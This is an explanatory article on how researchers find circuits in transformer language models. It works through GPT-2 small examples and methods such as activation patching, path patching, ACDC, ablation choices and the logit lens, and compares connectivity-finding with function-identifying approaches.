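# Finding circuits in transformers: methods that trace connections and methods that identify functions

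## What is a circuit in a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and scores every word or word fragment that could come next. An automatic training process sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so a company can build a model that works well without knowing how it gets from a question to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying the network's internal parts. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a subset of the network's components, together with the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour, such as continuing a number sequence or ending a sentence with the right name.

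Researchers found many of the best-known circuits in GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, but it remains the usual worked example because it has been studied so closely. Much larger models share its basic layout.

### One prompt from start to finish

The sensible next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", and GPT-2 small nearly always ranks it above "John" on prompts of this type. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains much of how the model does this.

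The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Each position keeps its own vector, which the model updates as it processes the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this the residual stream. The model's components pass information to one another through the residual stream, which does no processing of its own.

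GPT-2 small then applies 12 layers in order. Each layer has 12 attention heads followed by one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions, for instance from "Mary" to the end of the sentence. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a non-linear function, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. The numbers in the middle of that calculation are the MLP's neurons. Heads and MLPs all add their results to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

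Since every component only ever adds, the final residual stream is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{11}\sum_{h=0}^{11} a^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{11} m^{\ell}$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding, $a^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m^{\ell}$ is the output of that layer's MLP. Apart from some constant bias terms, the sum for GPT-2 small has 157 terms: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. All the main methods for finding circuits depend on this sum, because it lets a researcher change one component's contribution while leaving the other terms as they were.

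Describing the stream as a sum of terms needs two qualifications. First, the terms depend on each other. A head in layer 9 computes its output from what layers 0 to 8 have put into the stream, so changing an early term normally alters later ones. Second, the model applies layer normalisation, a rescaling step, before each component reads the stream and again before the unembedding, and the amount of rescaling depends on the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their equations because they can fold it into the neighbouring weights, up to a varying scale factor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this step leaves their measurements of what a head writes towards a given name improperly scaled, though the corrections they tried gave similar results.

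### What an attention head does

A head's calculation separates into a choice of where to read and a choice of what to write. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. For each pair of positions the head computes a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

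The weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern, and the constant $d_k$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. The QK matrix, the product of the head's query and key weights, determines which positions the head reads from. The OV matrix, the product of its value and output weights, determines what the head writes after reading from those positions.

In the Mary and John prompt, three heads are mainly responsible for producing the answer: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero). Wang and colleagues call them Name Mover Heads. At the last position they place on average 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and they write a vector into the stream that raises that name's logit. A score computed from the OV matrices alone suggests that they copy names in general, not just the correct one, so a head that attended to "John" would push the model towards "John".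 The correct answer therefore depends on where they attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write signals into the stream that feed into the Name Movers' queries and lower their attention to "John". When the researchers replaced those signals with signals from prompts about unrelated people, attention to the first "John" went up and attention to "Mary" went down.

Separating where a head attends from what it writes has odd side effects, which Elhage and colleagues found in very small models with a single attention layer. Suppose one head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The word "in" or "at" affects only how strongly the head attends back to "keep". What the head writes depends only on "keep", so it also makes the wrong phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. No setting of that one head's weights avoids this.

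### From the sum to a graph

Network diagrams usually show each layer feeding the next. For circuits that picture is misleading, because a component in layer 9 can take its input directly from one in layer 1. The residual sum explains why. A component $B$ reads the stream by multiplying it with an input matrix, and multiplying a sum is the same as multiplying each term and adding up:

$$W_{\text{in}}^{B}\, x = W_{\text{in}}^{B}\, x_0 + \sum_{A \text{ before } B} W_{\text{in}}^{B}\, o_A$$

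The output $o_A$ of each earlier component $A$ adds its own term to $B$'s input, however many layers lie between them. If $A$ writes with the matrix $W_{\text{out}}^{A}$, the product $W_{\text{in}}^{B} W_{\text{out}}^{A}$ describes how much of $A$'s output $B$ reads. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights because they act like direct connections, though the network has no explicit connections of this kind. A contribution stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by writing its negative. Each head reads from and writes to only a small share of the stream's dimensions, so an early head can leave information there that most later components hardly change.

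This gives the computational graph. Its nodes are components, and an edge runs from $A$ to $B$ wherever $A$'s output can enter $B$'s input. Edges run only from earlier to later components, so the graph has no loops. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Counting by hand gives 32,491 if each head has separate query, key and value inputs, and every input to a head, an MLP or the final output is connected to every earlier component. With a single input per head, the total is 11,611, so the size of the graph depends partly on how the researcher chooses to represent the model.

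Studies define nodes at different levels of detail. A node can be a whole layer, a head, one of a head's three inputs, or a single neuron. It can also be a learned feature, which is a direction in the model's activations that a second, separately trained network has identified. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing. Some studies also split each node by token position. For example, in the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, a node is a head at a particular position.

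The choice of level can change the conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models of two to four billion parameters, once with heads and whole MLPs as nodes and once with MLP neurons. They scored every node on each of 1,000 prompts per task, kept the top 10% for each prompt, and defined the task's circuit as the nodes kept for at least half the prompts. With one of their two scoring methods, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an individual prompt's circuit for heads and MLPs, but only 3.9% for neurons. However, with the same method, the circuits of heads and MLPs were hardly specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, whereas the difference was far larger for neurons. So a circuit of heads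 and MLPs may include many components that the model uses for almost everything, and a circuit of neurons may reflect the chosen prompts more than the task.

### Features first, components later

The word "circuit" had a narrower meaning when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for networks that classify images. A circuit's nodes were features, such as a detector for curves of a certain orientation, and its edges were the weights between features. On this account, a car detector combines detectors for wheels and windows, and one can see how from the weights. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that work on language models later extended the term to components such as attention heads.

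The extension made the search easier, because anyone can list a model's heads without first discovering its features. But nodes no longer came with an interpretation. In the older sense, a researcher had to identify a feature, such as a curve detector, before drawing it as a node. The name "head 9.6" gives only the head's location in the model. The head may do one recognisable job or several unrelated ones, and finding out which takes further work. Single neurons have the same problem. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

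Authors also differ on whether a circuit is a set of edges or a set of nodes. *Seeing Through Circuits*, a 2026 paper on vision transformers, defines it as a subset of the edges, while Li and Subramani select nodes and keep all the edges between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, where the result depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures the recovery. That seems the most accurate way to read the literature, and it means that "the circuit" for a task is usually shorthand for the one that a particular procedure found.

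### Clean and corrupted prompts

Researchers find the part of the graph that matters for one behaviour by comparing two prompts. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studies how GPT-2 small continues sequences. The clean prompt contains "1 2 3", which calls for "4". The corrupted prompt replaces "1 2 3" with "8 1 4", which puts three numbers in the same places but doesn't form a sequence. Any difference between the model's activations on the two prompts should therefore come from the sequence or the particular numbers. Researchers can then copy activations from one run into the other, a technique called patching, to see which differences affect the answer.

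The corrupted prompt determines which components the comparison can find. A component that only detects whether a number is present will behave much the same on "1 2 3" and "8 1 4", so comparing these prompts will tend to miss it, even if the model could not do the task without it.

The comparison also needs a measure of how well the model is doing. The usual one is the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong token:

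$$\text{logit}(\text{"4"}) - \text{logit}(\text{"3"}) = \ln \frac{p(\text{"4"})}{p(\text{"3"})}$$

Anything that raises both logits equally does not change the difference between them. Lan and colleagues use the last number of the sequence as the wrong token. A model that only repeated that number would score badly, so the measure mainly reflects the step from 3 to 4 and is largely unaffected by the general tendency to answer with a number. For the name task, Wang and colleagues report an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one. On a prompt with exactly that difference, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

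### Faithfulness

The standard test of a proposed circuit is to run it alone. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) represents a circuit as a list with a one or a zero for each edge of the graph. Edges marked one carry their values from the clean prompt, and edges marked zero carry their values from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is how closely the resulting output matches that of the full model. Testing the circuit as a whole matters because scores for single edges do not simply add up. Tan and colleagues show mathematically that the effect of changing one edge can depend on what another edge brings into the same component.

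Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the name task. To test it, they ablated all the other heads, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 in the full model to 3.10, so the circuit achieved 87% of the original performance. They had first tried replacing the outputs with zero and found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of earlier ones.

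Such percentages are less reliable than they look. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method shift the scores considerably, and they conclude that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. The scores also depend on which edges are kept. Bayat Makou and colleagues used two tests on circuits for a simple copying task in five small models. One test kept only the edges that the search had selected. The other kept every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge, which raised the same circuits' measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

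A circuit that scores well on faithfulness may still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each is perfectly faithful by itself, so a researcher who finds one has no reason from its score to look for the other.

### What a circuit diagram claims

Researchers normally present a finished circuit as a diagram of boxes and arrows. In the diagram by Lan and colleagues, the boxes include heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1, with arrows from 4.4 and 7.11 to 9.1. Each box has a short description of its role. Head 4.4, for example, detects neighbouring members of a sequence. The arrow from 7.11 to 9.1 needs justification, since many other heads also write to the stream that 9.1 reads. The label on 4.4 also needs justification, which a faithfulness score cannot provide, because shuffling all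 the labels in the diagram would not change the score.

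## What separates finding connections from finding functions?

The arrows and labels in a circuit diagram are based on different experiments. Lan and colleagues make this explicit by dividing their work into two types of stages. Connectivity Discovery uses causal mediation analysis to find the important connections between components, at whatever level of detail the researcher has chosen. Functionality Discovery describes the task each component handles and gives it a label people can understand. This division appears in 2023 versions of the paper, and the final version was published in 2024 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing.

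Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through something in between. In a circuit study, the cause is usually the switch from a clean prompt to a corrupted one, the outcome is the change in the logit difference, and the thing in between is a component or a connection. Lan and colleagues ablate one component at a time and keep it in the circuit if performance falls too far without it. They then test the signals between components in much the same way. So their connectivity stage selects nodes as well as edges.

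To find functions, they look at where heads attend and what heads write through their OV matrices. They also use the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation, to find the layer where the top prediction changes from the last member of the sequence to the next one.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Discovering and Interpreting Shared Components for Sequence Continuation Tasks*, Lan and Barez (2023) use separate terms for the two results. They first use ablation to locate a "connective" sub-circuit, which includes heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1. They then hypothesize that these heads also form a "functional" sub-circuit, which picks out the members of a sequence and predicts the next one. The ablations show that the heads matter for all three kinds of sequence in the study, but showing what each head does requires separate evidence.

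### The same head under both questions

Finding that a head affects the output does not establish what the head does. Suppose a researcher changes only the signal that head 9.9, one of the Name Movers in the Mary and John prompt, sends straight to the output, and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls. The head evidently matters, but it could have been raising the score of "Mary" or lowering the score of "John", because the logit difference responds equally to both.

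Wang and colleagues used other evidence to choose between such explanations. Rai and colleagues report that the more strongly the Name Movers attended to the correct name, the more they wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. For the copying score, Wang's team calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a particular name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for the Name Movers and less than 20% for an average head, which supports the label "copies the name it attends to".

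The copying test has the opposite gap because it doesn't measure whether a head contributes to the answer on prompts like the one about Mary and John. It uses the head's weights and a list of names, so a researcher could run it on all 144 heads and get a list of heads that copy names without learning which of them the model uses for this task.

### One step of a longer process

Researchers have done the most to automate the search for connections. ACDC, an algorithm from Conmy and colleagues, works through the graph and removes edges that make little difference to the output. Lan and colleagues remark that it automates only finding connections, not interpreting functions. Conmy and colleagues also acknowledge this limit, writing, "We automate one of the process' steps".

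In the process Conmy and colleagues describe, a researcher first chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a measure of performance, then decides how finely to divide the model into nodes. The next step is patching, which ACDC automates. Once the search has produced a circuit, the researcher still has to propose and test what each node does. Conmy and colleagues describe automating that work as an exciting direction for further research.

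One of ACDC's test cases shows the difference. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a two-digit number above 17. On this task ACDC returned 68 edges, all of which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found in a manual study. The manual study also found that some early components respond to the "17" and some later ones raise the scores for years above it. A reader with only the 68 edges would not know that any of the components had to do with years.

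In practice, though, Conmy and colleagues note that researchers repeat the steps with slightly different prompts or a different level of detail until they are satisfied with their explanation of the components. Repeated patching can help with that explanation. For a hypothetical head in the sequence task, patching in its activation from "8 1 4" might ruin the answer to "1 2 3", while patching in its activation from "5 6 7" changes almost nothing. Both replacements bring in different numbers, but only "8 1 4" breaks the sequence, so the head would seem to respond to the presence of a sequence more than to the particular numbers in it. Comparing two ordinary tests of importance thus gives a clue about the head's function. Lan and colleagues allow for such cases, noting in a footnote that a method they apply to one stage may also yield information about the other.

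### What goes in and what comes out

The table compares seven common methods. Activation patching, path patching, ACDC and direct logit attribution give evidence mainly about connectivity. Attention patterns, OV scores and the logit lens give evidence mainly about function.

| Method | Input | Does it intervene on the model? | Output | Claim that the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | A clean and a corrupted prompt, a component, a measure of performance | Yes, it replaces the component's activation | The change in the measure | The component matters for this behaviour, given this pair of prompts |
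| Path patching | The same, plus a receiving component or the final output | Yes, it replaces the signal along chosen routes only | The change in the measure | The signal that one component sends along this route matters |
| ACDC | A computational graph, clean and corrupted prompts, a measure, a threshold | Yes, edge by edge | A subgraph | Each removed edge made less difference than the threshold when the algorithm tested it |
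| Direct logit attribution | A prompt and one or two tokens to score | No | Each component's share of a logit or logit difference | The component pushes directly towards or against a token |
| Attention patterns | One or more prompts | No | A weight for each pair of positions | The head reads from these positions on these prompts |
| OV scores | A head's OV matrix and a list of tokens | No | How often the head's top outputs include the expected token | The head would write this kind of output if it attended to this kind of token |
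| Logit lens | A prompt and a point in the model | No | The highest-scoring tokens at that point | The activation already favours these tokens as the next one |

Most of these claims hold only for the prompts in the experiment. OV scores are the exception because they are computed from the model's weights, but they describe what a head would do under a condition that may never arise.

Direct logit attribution multiplies one component's output by the unembedding to get that component's share of a token's logit. Lan and colleagues do not list it under either stage, but it belongs with connectivity because it measures a component's direct effect on the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) likewise presents direct contributions to the logits as a way to find the components responsible for a prediction.

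The claim covers only direct effects, so a head whose sole effect was to steer the attention of the Name Movers would score near zero, even if the model could not answer without it. Activation patching would detect that head because it measures the total effect, including effects through later components.

The logit lens is limited in a different way because it can only reveal information that bears on the next token. Rai and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "English translation for nourriture is" with "food". The model may well represent the fact that "nourriture" is French, but the lens is unlikely to show this because "French" is not the token the model is about to predict.

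### Other ways to divide the work

Rai and colleagues divide the study of circuits into localisation, which means finding the components responsible for a behaviour, and interpretation, which means explaining how those components implement it. This is nearly the same as the division between finding connections and finding functions, but they also split interpretation into proposing a role for a component and testing it. Suppose an analysis suggests that a head lowers the score of whatever token it attends to. This is only a hypothesis at first, but if the researcher ablates the head and the suppression disappears, it has passed a test. Lan and colleagues would count both steps as Functionality Discovery, so their division does not distinguish a proposed label from a tested one. This is a serious omission for anyone reading a finished diagram, where the two kinds of label look identical.

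Rai and colleagues also ask for an interpretation of the edges. The edge from 7.11 to 9.1 may be important even if no one knows what information it carries. Lan and colleagues define functionality in terms of components, so it is unclear where the information carried by an edge fits in their definition.

Explaining a behaviour also differs from explaining a component. A label from a single circuit covers only the component's role in that circuit. To learn what head 9.9 does in general, a researcher has to study it on many tasks, which Rai and colleagues treat as a separate kind of project.

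Ferrando and colleagues make a different distinction, between localising the inputs or components responsible for a prediction and decoding the information stored in the model's representations. Their localisation is broader than Connectivity Discovery because it includes the words of the prompt. For example, deleting one word and measuring how much the probability of the answer changes counts as localisation, even though the researcher learns nothing about the model's parts. Their decoding identifies what a vector contains rather than what a component does. A researcher may find the name "Mary" in an activation without learning which head put it there or whether a later head reads it.

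Lan and colleagues conflate the two when they list the logit lens as a functionality method. They apply it to the output of whole layers, which mixes the contributions of many components. If the top predicted token changes from "3" to "4" across a layer, something in that layer probably contributed to the change, but identifying which component did so, and how, requires other evidence.

The two schemes classify attention patterns differently. Lan and colleagues treat them as evidence of function, while Ferrando and colleagues discuss attention weights among the ways to estimate how much each token contributes to another, which belongs to localisation. Both choices make sense, because a pattern on one prompt shows which positions a head draws on, and if the head attends from month to month across many prompts, a researcher can begin to infer its function. Ferrando and colleagues caution that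 attention weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply, so a head can attend strongly to a token and still move very little information from it.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three stages: decomposition, description and validation. A researcher first splits the network into parts, then describes what the parts do, then checks whether the descriptions are right. Like Rai and colleagues, they distinguish a proposed description from a tested one. They also treat the choice of parts as a problem in its own right, whereas Lan and colleagues mention it only as a setting of the connectivity stage. Li and Subramani found a contrast between circuits of heads and circuits of neurons, which suggests that the choice deserves the extra attention. However, none of the three stages is specifically for finding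 which parts matter for one behaviour. The scheme therefore has no clear place for a common kind of result, a list of important heads with no account of what they do.

Two of the three researchers who proposed the original division, including Lan, later co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that does not use connectivity and functionality as its main headings. Circuit discovery and causal verification share a chapter on circuits. The logit lens is in a chapter on intermediate representations, along with probing classifiers, small models trained to predict from an activation whether some property is present. Feature extraction methods have their own chapter. This arrangement is closer to the one in the primer by Ferrando and colleagues, because it separates the contents of an activation from the circuit that produces a behaviour.

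None of these schemes is clearly the right one. The two-way division is coarse, but it matches the arrows and labels that a reader has to judge. When a label is in doubt, the reader also needs the distinction between proposing and testing from Rai and colleagues.

### Why interventions do not mark the boundary

If methods are classified by what their results describe, the division between finding connections and finding functions differs from the division between causal and observational evidence. The two divisions seem to match in the work of Lan and colleagues, where the methods for connectivity intervene on the model and the methods for functionality mostly observe it. Their definitions encourage this reading, because they define Connectivity Discovery by a technique, causal mediation analysis, and Functionality Discovery by an aim, describing what components do.

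Patchscopes, a framework by Ghandeharioun and colleagues that Rai and colleagues describe, can test what information an activation carries. For example, to check whether the activation at the end of "Amazon's former CEO" contains the name Jeff Bezos, a researcher writes a second prompt of simple repetitions, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", which makes the model likely to repeat whatever comes next. The researcher then replaces the activation at the question mark with the one from the first prompt and lets the model continue the text. If it writes "Jeff Bezos", the activation carried information about that name.

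Patchscopes performs the same operation as activation patching, but for a different purpose. Activation patching measures how far the copied activation restores or damages a behaviour, whereas Patchscopes uses the model's continuation to read the activation's content. The result is evidence about function in the broad sense, because it concerns what information an activation carries. Although the experiment was an intervention, it doesn't show that the model was using the name for anything in the original prompt.

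The match also fails in the other direction. Direct logit attribution changes nothing in the model, yet it gives a component's direct effect on a logit. With the scale of the final layer normalisation held fixed, one can calculate how the logit would change if a component's term were removed from the residual sum. Effects that pass through later attention layers and MLPs can't be calculated this way, so researchers have to run the experiment or approximate its result.

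Ferrando and colleagues also describe a measure of connection between two heads that requires no prompt. It multiplies the heads' OV matrices and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. A high value means that the later head can readily pass on what the earlier one writes. Whether it does so on a given prompt also depends on where both heads attend, which the OV matrices don't determine.

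## How does patching show which components matter and connect?

For activation patching on the name task, a researcher can use the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Changing its second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt of the same length, which calls for "John" instead of "Mary". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

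1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher uses the corrupted prompt again but replaces one activation, such as the output of head 9.9, with its saved value from the clean run. The model computes everything later in the usual way.

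If the output moves from "John" towards "Mary", the activation contains something that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer. The researcher then repeats the third run for other components. Testing every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts, so researchers often use gradient approximations for larger models.

To compare components, Zhang and Nanda divide the change in the logit difference by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

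$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $LD$ is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The gap is 4 points and the patch recovers 3 of them:

$$\frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result. A component that pushes towards the wrong name can score below 0. The scores of different components can add up to more than 1, so the 0.75 isn't the component's share of the effect. For example, if A feeds B and B feeds C in a simple chain, restoring any one of them restores the answer, so all three score 1.

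Whether patching detects a component can depend on how its effect is measured. Head 11.10 lowers the score of the correct name. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, that name had an average probability of 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average, and a search based on probability missed the head. Measuring the logit difference revealed the head, but this measure can produce false positives, because a patch that damages the model may lower its confidence in the wrong name and look like a partial recovery.

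How researchers corrupt the prompt also affects the result. Some add random noise to the embeddings of the important words instead of replacing the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. Patching groups of five MLP layers gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely noticeable one with replaced words.

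Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. In the name task, replacing the repeated name swapped the two names' roles, but the Name Movers still attended strongly to a single name. With noise, these heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the signals from the four heads that steer the Name Movers recovered the whole logit difference after replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer replacing words to adding noise where a suitable replacement exists.

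### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, putting corrupted values into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this noising and the procedure described above denoising. Despite the names, neither needs random noise. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it.

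The two directions can select different components. Suppose A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output directly. Each component is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. In an AND circuit, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1. In an OR circuit, C is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| Circuit | Direction | Patch A alone | Patch B alone | Patch C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Denoising (clean into corrupted) | No change | No change | Restores the behaviour |
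| AND | Noising (corrupted into clean) | Breaks the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour |
| OR | Denoising (clean into corrupted) | Restores the behaviour | Restores the behaviour | Restores the behaviour |
| OR | Noising (corrupted into clean) | No change | No change | Breaks the behaviour |

Noising finds the whole AND circuit, but denoising finds only C, because restoring A has no effect while B is still 0. The results are reversed in the OR circuit, where breaking A has no effect while B is still 1.

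This makes a negative result hard to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting these techniques for non-experts, states that if the patched output is unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The AND circuit is a counterexample, since A contains information the output depends on, even though restoring A alone changes nothing.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the earlier components' clean activations, so restoring it makes those components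 unnecessary. Successful denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit and may miss everything upstream.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, in which the inputs to a component add up. Each input then has its own effect, so noising and denoising both find it. The paper proposes searching in both directions and comparing the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND relationships, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR relationships, and edges that both find are additive. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also proposes combining noising and denoising.

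The classification relies on the two searches being equally strict. If one keeps more edges than the other, some additive edges will look like AND or OR edges. Still, the combined search is useful because, as Chen and colleagues note, most circuit discovery work uses noising alone, which can't fully recover OR relationships. In their experiments, OR relationships typically joined backup paths with the same function, while AND relationships often joined paths with different functions that the model needed together.

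### What to put in a component's place

Noising needs a matched corrupted prompt for every clean one. Ablation can do without the matching, but the researcher still has to choose a replacement value. Suppose that, along one direction in the residual stream, a head writes 5 when a name has already appeared and 7 when it hasn't. Three common choices have different effects:

- Zero ablation writes 0, which later components never receive from this head in normal use.
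- Mean ablation writes 6 if the two cases are equally common in the reference prompts. This hides which case applies but keeps the value in its usual range.
- Resample ablation writes a value from another prompt, either 5 or 7. The value is realistic, but it may indicate the wrong case.

A large effect from zero ablation is therefore ambiguous. The model may depend on the difference between 5 and 7, or later components may only need a value near 6. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, with zero ablation, the extracted model had to keep more components to perform well. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes another option, which is to use a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible, so that any remaining loss is less likely to come from a badly chosen constant.

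Mean ablation depends on which prompts go into the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because every sentence in the name task repeats a name. An average over the task's own sentences would have preserved information about that repetition, which the model can use to find the answer. They also averaged only over sentences with the same template, so that a head's average kept its information about grammar.

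The choice between mean and resample ablation also affects how faithful a finished circuit appears. When Miller and colleagues retested the circuit from Wang's team, resample ablation gave systematically lower faithfulness scores than mean ablation, and the mean ablation scores rose as they averaged over more sentences.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend matched prompts over zero and mean ablation because a matched prompt isolates one kind of information. In their example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates components that handle the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that handle the landmark. Ablating a component could disrupt either kind of information, so the result would not show which kind the component handles.

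### Direct, indirect and total effects

Replacing a head's output changes its own term in the residual sum and, usually, what later components compute. Let $F(a, m)$ be the logit difference when the head writes $a$ and all later components write $m$, and let $m(a)$ be what those later components write in response to $a$. If the researcher replaces $a$ with $a'$, the effects are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
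\text{total} &= F(a', m(a')) - F(a, m(a))\\
\text{direct} &= F(a', m(a)) - F(a, m(a))\\
\text{indirect} &= F(a, m(a')) - F(a, m(a))
\end{aligned}
$$

The direct effect is the result of changing only the head's own term in the sum and keeping all later outputs as they were. The indirect effect is the result of keeping that term as it was and letting later outputs respond to the change in the head. Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect.

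If replacing the head's own contribution lowers the logit difference by 1 (the direct effect), and the resulting changes in later components lower it by another 2 (the indirect effect), the total effect is −3. The two effects add up exactly if the researcher holds the scale of the final layer normalisation fixed, because the logit difference is then a sum of contributions. If the scale can change, or if the measure is a probability, they add up only approximately. A head can have a large direct effect but a small total effect when later components compensate, as backup heads sometimes do.

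The same words have another meaning in causal mediation analysis, where the cause is normally a change of prompt. The total effect is the result of switching the whole prompt, and activation patching measures the indirect effect through one component. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) uses this meaning in a study of gender bias in GPT-2 models. In all but the smallest model, the indirect effect through all the attention heads together was larger than the direct effect, which here means the effect that bypassed the heads, not a head's own contribution to the logits.

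### Patching a single path

A component's total effect can't show where its output goes. Consider a model with only two components, $f_0$ followed by $f_1$. Its output is

$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The term $f_0(x)$ appears twice because it goes both to the output and to $f_1$. Ordinary patching changes both copies at once, so a change in the result doesn't show whether $f_1$ depends on $f_0(x)$. Path patching changes only one copy. Replacing the copy inside the brackets tests the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$, and replacing the one outside tests the edge from $f_0$ to the output.

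In a full transformer, the researcher chooses a sender and a receiver. Suppose the sender is head 7.9 and the receiver is the query input of head 9.9. The method of Wang and colleagues works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the output of 7.9 taken from the altered prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, but recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation.
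3. Save the query that 9.9 would have in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more and replace only the query of 9.9 with the saved one. Head 7.9 now has its original output, and the model recomputes everything after the altered query.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unmodified model.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 rules out routes such as 7.9 to 8.6 to 9.9. Recomputing later components in step 4 lets the altered query affect the answer as it normally would. The model also recomputes the MLPs in step 2, so the path from 7.9 to 9.9 includes any processing of the signal by the MLPs in layers 7 and 8. An arrow in a diagram by Wang's team therefore means that the effect doesn't pass through another head, which is a weaker claim than a direct connection in a graph where MLPs are nodes too.

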